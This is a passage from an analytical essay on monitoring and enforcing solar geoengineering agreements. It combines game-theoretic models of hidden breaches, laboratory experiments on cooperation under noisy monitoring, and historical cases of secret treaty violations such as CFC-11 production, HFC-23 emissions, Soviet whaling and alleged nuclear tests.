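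To avoid it, A would accept either joint deployment or a moratorium, under which neither country intervenes. B prefers the moratorium. Heyen and colleagues assume that the moratorium prevails when both countries would accept either treaty but prefer different ones. Their total loss here is therefore 82, slightly more than if A had cooled alone. Joint deployment is more likely when the two countries want somewhat more similar temperatures. If the threat brings about joint deployment, their total loss falls, but at least one of them does worse than if A had cooled alone.

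Unlike trade sanctions, counter-geoengineering does not require B to know who is responsible, because it offsets the total cooling. But it is a dangerous response to a false alarm, because if there is no SAI to cancel, B warms the planet, and other states might reasonably treat that as a breach.

### Force and sudden termination

A state could destroy the aircraft or bases used for SAI. But the states able to sustain SAI against opposition are major powers, and Parker and colleagues warn that if one attacked another, it might start a general war. Taking that risk would be out of proportion to most disputes about temperature. Millard-Ball considers a weaker target, a small island state that deploys SAI to avoid being submerged. Force would be easier to use against such a state, but voters in democracies might sympathise with the islanders.

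Stopping a large programme could also harm the states that stopped it. SAI masks the warming from greenhouse gases without removing them, so temperatures rise rapidly if it ends abruptly, an effect known as termination shock. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) notes that the size of the spike depends on the stock of carbon in the atmosphere. Stopping a programme that has masked 0.1°C of warming would do little damage. If the programme has masked 1°C, much of that warming could return within a few years, whereas the planet currently takes decades to warm that much.

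In an invented example, a violator adds 0.1°C of cooling every year. Other states lose 1 a year for each degree of unwanted cooling, and a sudden stop causes them a one-time loss of 10m², where m is the cooling already in place in degrees. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, ending that cooling permanently is worth 10m to them. Stopping it suddenly is worthwhile only while m is below 1°C, so they have ten years to act. A violator can protect itself against a sudden stop by expanding its programme, especially if emissions keep rising meanwhile. Other states would probably notice a large programme within its first year, so slow decisions are a greater danger here than slow detection.

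The states could demand a gradual end instead. *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (2026) would require every SAI system to allow a phase-down over years to a decade. Five years may be fast, since *Atmospheric Methane Removal as a Third Climate Intervention* (2026) uses five years to represent rapid cessation in its scenarios. A slow end protects the climate but reduces L, because a violator that winds down evenly over ten years keeps, on average, about half its cooling during that time.

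### What changes when the breach is hidden

The models of Millard-Ball, Finus and Furini, Heyen and colleagues, and McEvoy and colleagues all assume that countries see what the others deploy. The table extends them by adding a detection probability p to the payoffs in the examples above, using the threshold b/(b + pL). For each agreement, it shows the country with the stronger reason to breach. The first two agreements use different units from the last two, but this doesn't affect the thresholds.

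| Agreement and threat | b | L | Lowest δ, p = 1 | Lowest δ, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emission cuts, backed by SAI (d = 8) | 17.7 | 9.5 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Emission cuts, backed by shifting the burden (d = 20) | 17.7 | 2.8 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Moratorium, backed by counter-geoengineering | 54 | 20 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Joint deployment, backed by counter-geoengineering | 20 | 31 | 0.39 | 0.87 |

Of the punishments in the first two rows, only the second is renegotiation-proof. It is also milder, so it requires more patience at either level of detection. A threat that states would carry out may therefore require better monitoring than one they would probably abandon.

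Joint deployment appears easier to sustain than a moratorium if p is the same for both. But p is probably higher for the moratorium, because other states would notice a large new programme far more easily than excess deployment in a joint one. With p = 0.95 for the moratorium and 0.1 for joint deployment, the thresholds become 0.74 and 0.87 respectively, so the moratorium is easier to sustain.

The veto that Parker and colleagues describe is also weaker, because State B cannot counter SAI it has not noticed, and A can avoid notice by deploying a little at a time. The veto remains effective against large programmes, which B has most reason to stop.

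Payments must more than cover the free driver's loss from complying if they are to deter hidden cheating. In the five-state example, the free driver needs 0.325 a year to be as well off complying as cooling openly. If it receives exactly that, it loses nothing when the payments stop, so it may as well take the money and cheat until it is caught. At δ = 0.9, the payment has to be 0.363 if the probability of detection, p, is 0.95, and 0.686 if p is 0.1.

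The margin hardly matters for small breaches. An extra 0.02°C of cooling is worth only 0.005 a year to this state. With p = 0.05, a single deduction of 0.11 after an alarm, less than a third of a year's payment, would deter the breach. The paying states could make this deduction while keeping the rest of the agreement in place, so it is a far more believable threat than letting cooling rise to 1.5°C over such a small excess.

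Emission cuts made in advance depend least on detecting aerosols. In Millard-Ball's model, no country wants SAI once total cuts reach 30, so there is no deployment to hide. The anti-driver incentive also reduces the amount of SAI that the free driver wants before it has deployed any. Countries then need to monitor the cuts instead. If one secretly falls short, demand for SAI returns, and the others may not know why.

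## How people cooperate in experiments with noisy monitoring

The models so far assume that governments can predict the consequences of a breach and respond to alarms as planned. Economists have tested similar assumptions by paying people, mostly students, to play games like those in the models. To imitate a game with no known end, a computer ends play after each round with a fixed probability. The probability that play continues takes the place of the discount factor δ, because a future payoff is worth less if the game may end before players receive it.

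### More noise, less cooperation

In *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) had 240 students play in pairs with a continuation probability of 0.9. Each player earned 25 points a round if both cooperated and 16 if neither did. If only one defected, the defector earned 28 and the other player earned 15. The breach gain b was therefore 3 and the punishment loss L was 9, so a δ of 0.25 would have been enough to sustain cooperation under perfect monitoring.

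After each round, both players saw the same noisy number, which averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had defected and 16 if both had defected. In one of the two control treatments, players saw no number. In the other, they saw exactly what their partner had done but changed partners after every round. The table gives payoffs as a share of the gains from cooperation, so 0% means 16 points a round and 100% means 25.

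| Noise (standard deviation) | Most that equilibrium play allows | What players obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% |
| 1.4 | 95% | 77% |
| 5.7 | 49% | 70% |
| 14.1 | 0% | 47% |
| No signal | 0% | 27% |
| New partner every round | 0% | 42% |

Cooperation fell as noise increased, but much more gradually than the theory predicts. Players cooperated less than the theoretical maximum when the signal was accurate, and more than that maximum when it was noisy.

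The theoretical figures follow from p and q. With noise of 5.7, the best possible alarm sounds in 12% of rounds when both players cooperate and in 19% when one defects. With noise of 14.1, no alarm can be more than 1.22 times as likely after a breach as after compliance. The earlier condition, (p − q)L > qb, requires a ratio above 1.33 here, so cooperation fails however patient the players are.

Yet players with that very noisy signal obtained 47% of the gains. Fear of punishment probably explains little of this, since players who changed partners every round, and so could not punish each other later, did about as well.

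Players also had to learn how useful the signal was. In their first game they did about equally well in every treatment, but differences appeared by the third game. Players with useful signals then cooperated more as the session went on, while the others cooperated less. States negotiating their first SAI agreement would have no such practice, so they might trust a poor monitoring system too much or a good one too little.

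Few players seem to have used the permanent punishment that works best in theory. In all but one of the noise treatments, the rule that best fits their choices is to cooperate if the latest number is above a cut-off and defect if it is below. Under this rule, punishment ends as soon as a number is above the cut-off.

### Giving the benefit of the doubt

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber looked more closely at how people respond to a possible accident. They recruited 384 people at Harvard to play in pairs, with a 7/8 chance after each round that the game would continue. In the main treatments, each choice had a 1/8 chance of being switched to its opposite. Players learned when their own choice had been switched, but not when their partner's had.

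A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment. When the partner gained 5, the payoffs were exactly those of the two-state game used throughout, and the 64 people who played it cooperated 61% of the time. People cooperated 32% of the time when the partner gained 3, a treatment in which the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round.

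The next table covers the treatments with a benefit of 8, where the error rate varied.

| Error rate | Participants | Cooperation overall | Cooperated after partner's first defection | Resumed cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 58 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 90 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

A small error rate did no measurable harm, because people became more tolerant. Many explained afterwards that they had assumed a partner's first defection was an error. Under the most common cooperative strategies, people responded only after two or three defections.

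Waiting for two defections in a row before punishing reduces false alarms in the same way as the two-year review described earlier. But a partner who defects every other round rarely triggers the punishment. In simulations by Fudenberg and colleagues, such a player could exploit the most forgiving version of this strategy. A state could do the same by exceeding its quota in alternate years.

Even so, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones wherever cooperation was an equilibrium. A 2016 replication by another team found a statistically significant effect in the same direction, according to the entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in FORRT's database of replications.

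### Private and delayed evidence

In theory, cooperation is hardest to sustain under private monitoring, where each player sees only its own signal. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, compared private monitoring with other forms while keeping expected payoffs the same. Participants played in pairs, and after each round the game had a 90% chance of continuing. In each round, a player earned about 42 points if both cooperated, 20 if neither did, 50 for defecting alone and 12 for cooperating alone. Under imperfect monitoring, each signal was wrong 10% of the time.

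| Monitoring | Participants | Cooperation in round one | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 66 | 65% | 46% |
| Noisy, both signals public | 68 | 73% | 58% |
| Noisy, each signal private | 72 | 61% | 46% |

People cooperated as much with private signals as with perfect information. This is hard to reconcile with the theorem of Cavounidis and colleagues, which rules out robust cooperation when private errors are independent, as they were here. Ordinary goodwill alone doesn't explain the result either, because cooperation in round one was well above what a model fitted to 122,233 choices in earlier experiments predicts for people who meet only once.

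Tolerance again seems to be the explanation. All of the most common cooperative strategies under noisy monitoring overlooked a first defection, while none of those under perfect monitoring did. Aoyagi and colleagues conclude in the 2019 published version that this change of strategy reduces the damage from noise.

The players knew the error rate, which may have helped them cooperate. It may also have helped that they saw a full record after each game of what both sides had done and observed, so they could learn how often their suspicions had been wrong. States might never learn this, and those watching the same plume would make correlated errors. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) test whether players can exploit correlated signals in a repeated game.

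There is less evidence on the detection lag k. According to Aoyagi and Fréchette, a 1999 experiment by Cason and Khan found that delaying information about past contributions to a public good made no significant difference to how much players contributed. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, varied how long players had to wait to change their output in a market with noisy prices. Reacting quickly normally helps people cooperate, but that advantage disappeared under imperfect monitoring. This is consistent with the theory that quick reactions to noisy evidence cause unnecessary punishment.

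### Punishing on unreliable evidence

In the games above, players could punish only by ceasing to cooperate. In other experiments they can pay to reduce a particular person's earnings, which is closer to a trade sanction. People in these experiments do contribute and pay to punish, even though the games usually last a fixed number of rounds. If everyone cared only about money, nobody would pay to punish in the last round, so nobody would do so in earlier rounds either, and nobody would contribute.

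Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, put 192 people into groups of four for ten rounds. Each person received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to contribute to a common pot. Every token contributed paid 0.4 to each member, including the contributor. Each member then saw a separate signal of what each of the others had given, and a wrong signal showed a different amount, chosen at random. In most groups, members could then spend one token to reduce another member's earnings by three. The last column includes the cost of punishment to both sides, and the last row comes from an earlier experiment in the same laboratory.

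| Accuracy of signals | Punishment possible | Average contribution | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 16.8 | 56% |
| 90% | Yes | 16.4 | 46% |
| 50% | Yes | 11.3 | 10% |
| 50% | No | 8.8 | 44% |
| 100% | No | 9.2 | 46% |

When half of the signals were wrong, groups that could punish ended up much poorer than groups that could not. Not punishing would have avoided this, but members punished one another more often, on 25% of occasions with the worst signals compared with 13% with perfect ones. The average punishment became slightly milder.

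Under Harstad's model, the better approach is the opposite, a high threshold for raising an alarm and a severe response. The signals in the experiment were accurate enough for this to help. Even at 50% accuracy, a reading of zero appeared half the time for someone who had given nothing, but only 2.5% of the time for someone who had given everything. Members who punished only after a reading of zero would rarely have punished a full contributor, although a free rider could have escaped punishment by giving one token.

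In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2011) varied the severity of punishment. Their 339 students played in groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, a student either kept 20 tokens or contributed them all, which paid 10 tokens to every group member. In the noisy treatments, a contribution had a 10% chance of appearing in the public record as "no contribution", but a failure to contribute always appeared correctly. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the target under regular punishment and six under strong punishment.

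| Punishment available | Contribution, accurate records | Earnings, accurate records | Contribution, 10% false records | Earnings, 10% false records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| Regular | 12.4 | 23.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| Strong | 17.6 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

With false records and regular punishment, players earned less than the 20 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. The evidence that regular punishment lowered earnings is mixed, since the effect is significant in a regression but not in a simpler comparison of group averages. Strong punishment raised contributions a great deal, but its costs used up most of the benefit.

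The theory predicts a much better outcome. Every failure to contribute was recorded (p = 1), and 10% of contributions were wrongly recorded as "no contribution" (q = 0.1). A player who kept their tokens gained 10, and taking 12 tokens from a player after every record of "no contribution" would have cancelled that gain. If everyone had then contributed, false records would have cost each player about 1.6 tokens a round under the regular option, leaving each with 28.4.

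Actual punishments were too small and too scattered to do this. On average, players who kept the tokens lost only 4.9 more to punishment than contributors did under the regular option, and 7.6 more under the strong one. Players also sometimes punished people whose record showed a contribution.

### What wrongful punishment does

People in the laboratory cooperate less after being wrongly punished, unlike innocent players in the equilibrium models, who accept an occasional mistaken penalty and keep cooperating. Grechenig and colleagues found that each punishment point raised the next contribution of someone who had given less than average by about 0.7 tokens and lowered that of someone who had given the average or more by about 0.5 tokens. These reactions did not differ significantly with the accuracy of the signals, so people seem not to have excused wrongful punishment even when the evidence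 was poor.

Ambrus and Greiner found a similar reaction, but contributors minded punishment less when their public record was wrong than when it was right, presumably because they could see why they had been punished. They still became less likely to contribute. An inspectorate that published its evidence might therefore limit resentment after a false alarm, but would probably not prevent it.

The earlier model's estimated loss of qb/(p − q) per period is too low if people respond this way, because it leaves out the contributions that innocent parties later withhold. Grechenig and colleagues apply their findings to international law, where evidence is often poor and states impose sanctions themselves. They argue for high standards of proof, and for no sanctions at all if the evidence cannot meet them. They think that reducing the sanction to match the doubt still harms innocent parties and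 deters too little.

Cooperation can improve when individuals no longer decide alone whom to punish. Ambrus and Greiner (2015), in *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability*, found that groups cooperated more and earned more when members voted on whom to punish, whether or not monitoring was noisy, mainly because majorities rarely punished contributors. However, Fischer et al. (2016), in *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment*, found that letting only one player punish ended the punishment of contributors but did not increase cooperation. For an SAI agreement, this favours having the parties vote on sanctions over letting each state impose them on its own evidence.

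Sousa (2010) found that sanctions also failed to promote cooperation when free riders were unlikely to be punished. The compliance formula predicts this too, but Sousa's explanation is that people need to see punishment happen before they fear it. If so, an agreement that relied on a severe but very rare penalty would deter defection less than the formula implies.

### A geoengineering game with nothing hidden

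Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020) tested the free-driver problem directly in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*. Participants made decisions in two-person teams, because teams tend to act more rationally than individuals. They first played ten rounds in groups of two teams, then 15 rounds in twelve groups of six teams (144 people). The instructions never mentioned the climate.

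Each team received 150 points a round. It lost 4 points for each unit of cooling it produced and 10 for each unit by which total cooling differed from its ideal. Two teams in each group had an ideal of 2 units, two had 6 and two had 10. The group's total earnings were highest when total cooling was 6 units.

After each round, every team saw the total cooling and how much each of the others had produced. Detection and attribution were therefore perfect, but the teams had made no agreement and could not fine anyone. As in Weitzman's model, seeing who was responsible did not restrain anyone. Total cooling averaged 9.8 units, almost exactly the amount preferred by the teams that wanted the most, and groups earned 82% of the maximum.

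In half of the groups, teams could also produce warming. The average in these groups fell to 5.97 units, very close to the best level, but they earned only 34% of the maximum, half of what theory predicted. Cooling and warming that cancelled out accounted for 22 of the 66 percentage points lost. Most of the rest came from large swings in the total, which was zero or below in 23% of rounds and 15 or above in 16%. Teams knew exactly what the others had just done but could not predict what they would do next. States using counter-geoengineering would have the same difficulty, and would also face delays and measurement errors.

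In *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues then let players pay each other to limit cooling. Such payments work well in theory, but in the experiment they had only a modest effect, especially in larger groups. The payments to free drivers discussed earlier may therefore be harder to arrange than their cost suggests.

### How far students can stand in for governments

In the University of Bologna's *Solar geoengineering to cool the earth*, Marco Casari, one of the researchers behind the geoengineering game, compares such experiments to testing an aircraft prototype in a wind tunnel. The test can reveal a design flaw, but it doesn't show how the aircraft will perform in service. Similarly, there is reason to doubt a rule that fails among students who have simple instructions and know the error rates, though even a rule that works for them might fail among states.

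The levels of cooperation are the results least likely to apply elsewhere, because they depend heavily on the payoffs. In Aoyagi and Fréchette's experiment, players who changed partners every round obtained 42% of the gains. In two other experiments with less favourable payoffs, cooperation under similar conditions fell to about 5% or less. The finding that poor signals reduce cooperation is more likely to apply elsewhere, although results differ across experiments when the amount of noise is small.

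Participants also played for small stakes, typically earning the equivalent of $20 to $35, and decided quickly. Those in the study by Fudenberg and colleagues took an average of 1.3 seconds over each choice. Ministries would take months, consult lawyers and scientists, and perhaps avoid some impulsive punishment. But ministers also answer to voters, who may be as angry about an apparent breach as the student participants.

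Anonymity probably made punishment less accurate than it would be among states. In both public-goods experiments with noisy signals, the computer reshuffled or concealed identities between rounds, so nobody could track a particular member's behaviour. States know whom they are dealing with, and can talk, ask for explanations and inspect before they respond. They also remember old grievances, which anonymity largely prevented in the experiments.

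The largest gap is that players in all these experiments could not make a breach harder to detect, because the researchers fixed the error rates. A government planning a covert aerosol programme could choose its size, timing and location to reduce the chance of detection.

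## What happened when real treaties were secretly violated

Real violators choose what to hide, and some have kept large breaches secret for decades. The table compares four cases. The CFC-11 and whaling violations are well established. Nobody has shown who is responsible for most of the excess HFC-23 emissions, and China denies the US accusation that it conducted a nuclear test.

| | CFC-11 | HFC-23 | Soviet whaling | Nuclear tests |
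|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden activity | New production of a banned gas | Emissions about 12,000 tonnes a year above reported levels | About 179,000 whales, a third of the catch | Alleged small underground explosions |
| Duration | About six years before discovery | Since 2015, and continuing | 45 years from the first secret catches to disclosure | Alleged test in 2020, public accusation in 2026 |
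| Evidence | Air samples | Air samples | A Russian official and Soviet records | US intelligence and a faint seismic signal |
| Culprit | A region, for about half of the rise | A region, for about 40% of the gap | Known, but only afterwards | Accused state denies it |
| Consequence | Emissions fell within about a year | More scientific reports | None | A US announcement that it would test too |

### CFC-11: a breach that stopped after exposure

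CFC-11 damages the ozone layer and warms the climate. Manufacturers used it for decades in polyurethane insulation, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. The Montreal Protocol required countries to end production by 2010. Old foam still leaks the gas, so scientists expected emissions to decline gradually.

The amount of trichlorofluoromethane in the atmosphere fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, but then declined 50% more slowly than expected, as Chemistry World's *Surprise increase in trichlorofluoromethane emissions linked to east Asia* reported. In 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues calculated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, or about a quarter. Countries had reported almost no production. The rise did not look like leakage from old foam, so Montzka's team concluded that somebody was making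 the gas again.

Finding the source took another year. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of eastern China, record sharp peaks when polluted air passes over. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) combined these peaks with wind models and estimated that eastern China emitted 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with an error of 3,000 tonnes. At least 40% to 60% of the global rise came from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces, according to Inside Climate News' *Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant's Mysterious Rise to East China*, but nobody has located the source of the rest.

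Air samples could identify a region but not a factory. Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, approached Chinese foam companies directly and reported in 2018 that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11.

Emissions then fell quickly. Eastern China emitted 5,000 tonnes in 2019, give or take 1,000, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021). That was about 10,000 tonnes less than in a typical year between 2014 and 2017, and below the average for 2008–2012. NASA scientist Qing Liang attributes the decline to action in China and perhaps elsewhere, according to Meteorological Technology International's *NASA-funded network tracks the rise and fall of ozone pollutants*.

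Other countries did not need to impose sanctions. The violators appear to have been private companies that were also breaking Chinese law. The Chinese government gained little from the companies' savings and had its reputation to protect, so its b was small and even a mild L was enough to induce compliance.

### HFC-23: a known gap without a known culprit

HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics. It is a greenhouse gas thousands of times more powerful than carbon dioxide. The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol requires countries to destroy this by-product "to the extent practicable".

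In *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025) compare countries' reports on HFC-23 with measurements of the gas in the atmosphere. The measurements imply that the world emitted 14,200 ± 700 tonnes in 2023, which is 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes more than the total based on countries' reports. From 1995 to 2014 the two totals differed by an average of only 700 ± 1,000 tonnes, so a fault in the method is unlikely to explain the gap. Chemical reactions in the atmosphere also produce HFC-23, but less than 220 tonnes a year.

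The gap opened in 2015, when a few developing countries began to report destroying much more of the gas. If they had destroyed as much as they said, global emissions should have fallen sharply, but they rose. Either the countries destroyed less than they reported, or emissions from another source increased at the same time. Some of the destruction was probably real, because from 2015 to 2019 the gap averaged about 4,000 tonnes a year less than the amount reported destroyed.

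Until about 2013, a UN carbon-credit scheme paid for much of the destruction and verified it, mostly in China. Reports and measurements agreed while the scheme operated and diverged soon after it ended. This timing also suggests that the end of the scheme may have contributed to the divergence, but payments and verification ended together, so this case cannot show which mattered more.

The South Korean station again provides the best evidence of where the emissions came from. Eastern China emitted 5,600 tonnes in 2023, give or take 700, while China reported 900 tonnes for the whole country. The excess accounts for 40% of the global gap, give or take 10 percentage points. Discrepancies elsewhere were smaller. Countries in north-western Europe emitted about 150 tonnes but had reported about 20, and Australia emitted less than it reported.

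Together, the regional estimates account for only 43% of global emissions. The South Korean station does not cover all of China, and Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia and the United States have had no estimates based on atmospheric measurements since 2019. These five countries report producing little of the gas, but they may be under-reporting.

The wording of the obligation also protects a violator. The fund that helps developing countries comply takes "to the extent practicable" to mean emitting no more than 0.1% of the weight of HCFC-22 produced. The global figure in 2023 was 1.1%. A country accused of exceeding 0.1% could still argue that it had done what was practicable.

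The parties have so far responded by asking the scientists for a report in 2023 and an update in 2024. According to Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*, what countries will do about the emissions is still an unanswered question. Global emissions have fallen 16% from their 2018–2019 peak but barely changed between 2022 and 2023.

### Soviet whaling: false reports for decades

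The Soviet Union signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1946. From 1948 it secretly killed protected species, undersized animals and nursing mothers. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, put the total Soviet catch at 534,119 whales, of which 178,726 went unreported. The uncertainty is a few thousand whales. Both figures appear to include an estimated 5,600 sperm whales that *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* adds for years without true records.

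The average conceals how selective the false reports were:

| Species and region | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback, Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right whale, Antarctic | 4 | 3,368 |
| Sperm whale, Antarctic | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin whale, Antarctic | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| North Pacific right whale | 11 | 681 |

The fleets reported more fin whales than they killed. Ivashchenko and Clapham are not sure why, but suggest that the fleets may have needed to report enough legal catches to account for their products.

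False data also misled the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which set the rules. In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets killed large numbers of small female sperm whales but reported mostly males. The IWC therefore lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift hunting towards females. The Soviet fleets had already severely depleted the females, leaving fewer whales for other members, and the IWC's change made the damage worse.

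The motive came from inside the Soviet system. Planners in Moscow set production targets without regard to how many whales were left, and crews that met the targets earned bonuses of 25% to 60% of their salary. After a successful year, planners often raised the next year's target. A model of what the Soviet Union gained as a country would have left out most of this incentive.

Soviet inspectors sailed with the fleets and sometimes recorded violations accurately. In 1966, they reported that one fleet had taken 4,391 of its 6,006 whales in violation of the rules. But the reports went to Moscow, not to the IWC. *Soviet Illegal Whaling*, by Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, says that in practice the inspectors mostly helped the fleets meet their targets.

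Norway proposed international observers in 1954, but the scheme did not start until 1972. Soviet delegates refused to discuss it until all whaling countries were in the convention, then until governments had ratified an agreement on quotas, and then until others agreed to renegotiate those quotas. They also wanted observers on Soviet ships to come only from communist countries. In a secret report, one Soviet fleet predicted that humpbacks, then 43% of its catch, would disappear from the catch completely once foreign inspectors arrived.

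Large-scale illegal whaling ended in 1972, although Ivashchenko and colleagues found that smaller illegal catches continued with observers on board. The observers probably helped end the large-scale catches, but by then the fleets had already killed many of the whales they wanted.

Other IWC members had reasons for suspicion. The Soviet Union expanded its Antarctic fleets from two to four while promising to take only a fifth of the total catch. Shore stations in Australia and New Zealand ran out of humpbacks and closed. Ivashchenko and Clapham conclude that many people at the IWC knew of illegal Soviet whaling, though probably not its scale. Some may have assumed that a planned economy was simply running its ships at a loss. Japan was falsifying some of its data and resisting lower catch limits, so it had little reason to press the matter.

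Full disclosure came only after the Soviet Union collapsed. According to NOAA Fisheries, Alexei Yablokov, an adviser to Boris Yeltsin, told an American biologist in 1993 that the reported catches were too low. Former Soviet biologists then helped reconstruct the true figures. No penalty followed, since the state that had broken the rules no longer existed.

Soviet whaling shows the risk of relying on insiders to reveal a violation. If 1,000 people know a secret and each independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it per year, the rate used earlier for a covert aerosol programme, the chance of a leak is 63% per year. Soviet whaling involved seven factory fleets, some with more than 20 catcher boats, yet the full story took 45 years to emerge. Revealing the true records was a crime, and people who fear the same punishment and receive the same bonuses do not decide independently whether to speak.

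### A duty to report that nobody enforces

American law on weather modification shows that reports can be unreliable even without a conspiracy. Since the early 1970s, anyone who tries to change the weather in the United States has had to notify the federal government. The rule covers SAI as well as cloud seeding, which aims to produce rain or snow. Operators must report to NOAA at least ten days before they start and within 45 days of finishing. The maximum fine for deliberately failing to report is $10,000.

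GAO's *Weather Modification* (2026) examined a random sample of 111 of the 1,084 files in NOAA's public database. It estimates that 78% of initial reports contain at least one error (95% confidence interval: 68% to 86%), compared with 21% of later reports (13% to 31%). About a third of initial reports lack the required map.

The auditors compared the database with state governments' websites and found that four of ten states had published activities that were entirely missing from it. The operators may not be to blame in every case, because two could prove they had sent reports that the auditors could not find in the database.

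NOAA does not look for missing reports and has never imposed a fine. One state official told GAO there was "really…no reason to report". Only four files described solar geoengineering. NOAA asked one operator for reports only after outsiders revealed what it was doing, and that operator had not known the law applied to it. NOAA agreed with GAO's three recommendations, but GAO still listed all three as open in May 2026.

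Most of these operators had little to hide, and an error in a form is not a secret breach, but that makes the result more worrying for a treaty that relies on declarations. If 78% of initial reports from mostly harmless projects contain mistakes, inspectors who find an error in a state's SAI declaration will have trouble telling carelessness from cheating. Frequent innocent errors raise q, and a violator can pass off a false declaration as one of them.

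### Nuclear tests near the limit of detection

States have built a far better monitoring system for nuclear explosions than for any environmental treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is not in force, because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, but its monitoring network already operates. Most of the 321 planned stations and 16 planned laboratories are working. The stations detect vibrations in the ground and oceans and very low-pitched sounds in the air, and sample the air for radioactive material. The organisation that runs the network spends roughly $130 million a year, compared with less than $1 million for the American network of aerosol balloons.

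The network detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which had a yield of less than 1,000 tonnes of TNT. But North Korea announced its tests, so these detections are weak evidence of how well the network would detect explosions that a state tries to hide.

A state can weaken the seismic signal of a nuclear test by exploding the device in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. In an American trial in Mississippi in 1966, a cavity made the signal about 70 times weaker. Digging a large enough cavity in secret and keeping radioactive gas inside are difficult, but decoupling means a larger explosion might go undetected.

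In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior official at the US State Department, accused China of preparing nuclear tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes and of carrying one out on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling to hide its activities. China denied the accusation. Another American official then pointed to a magnitude 2.75 seismic event near China's test site, which a station in Kazakhstan had recorded.

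Robert Floyd, who heads the monitoring organisation, confirmed that the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. He said that the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, that these events were far below that level, and that the data alone could not establish their cause. The signal could therefore have come from a hidden test or from something harmless. American intelligence agencies may have better evidence, but other states have not seen it and cannot check it.

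Caution is reasonable because similar suspicions have proved wrong. In August 1997, American officials suspected a Russian test after a small seismic event near the Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya. Further analysis placed the event under the Kara Sea, well away from the site, and it was almost certainly an earthquake.

Attribution can fail too. In September 1979, an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern ocean that resembled an atmospheric nuclear explosion, which a treaty had banned. Many analysts suspect that Israel tested a weapon, perhaps with South African help, but a US government panel judged that the flash was probably not nuclear, and no state faced any penalty.

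Doubtful evidence can still have serious consequences. In October 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and he later claimed that Russia and China were testing secretly. Resuming American tests would be the kind of mistaken punishment that ends cooperation in the models if the accusations are false, but restraint would reward a violator if they are true.

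### Alerts without consequences

Methane emissions are a case where detection is not followed by a penalty. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs a system that finds large methane leaks by satellite and notifies the governments and companies responsible. The system can identify the site and often the operator, so it has solved most of the detection and attribution problems in the earlier cases.

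By June 2026 the system had sent more than 5,000 alerts to 33 countries. UNEP (2026) reported a response rate of only 13%, and a response means only that somebody investigated and sent information back. A July UN News report, republished by Global Issues as *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026), repeated the figure, which is the most recent available. According to New Energy World, UNEP calculates the rate by source over a rolling twelve months, so several alerts about one leak do not count separately.

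Repairs are much rarer. UNEP had verified just over 40 by June and 46, at sources in 13 countries, by November, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). One repair, in Algeria, ended a leak that had lasted decades.

The response rate to leak alerts rose from 1% to 12% in about two years, to October 2025, according to UNEP. Ten countries now answer at least 80% of their alerts, which is UNEP's global target for 2030. Attention and technical help can evidently change behaviour without punishment, at least in countries willing to cooperate. But this is a favourable case, because many leaks are also cheap to fix. A state that had deliberately started an aerosol programme would have more to lose by stopping.

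The 13% measures how often emitters reply to a notice, and most of these emitters have broken no treaty. It is therefore not an estimate of ρ, the chance that other states punish a breach they have detected. But it shows how little detection may achieve when L is close to zero.

### The violations that nobody found

Estimating p and k from these cases, for instance by averaging how long each violation lasted before discovery, would give wrong values because historians can only study violations that came to light.

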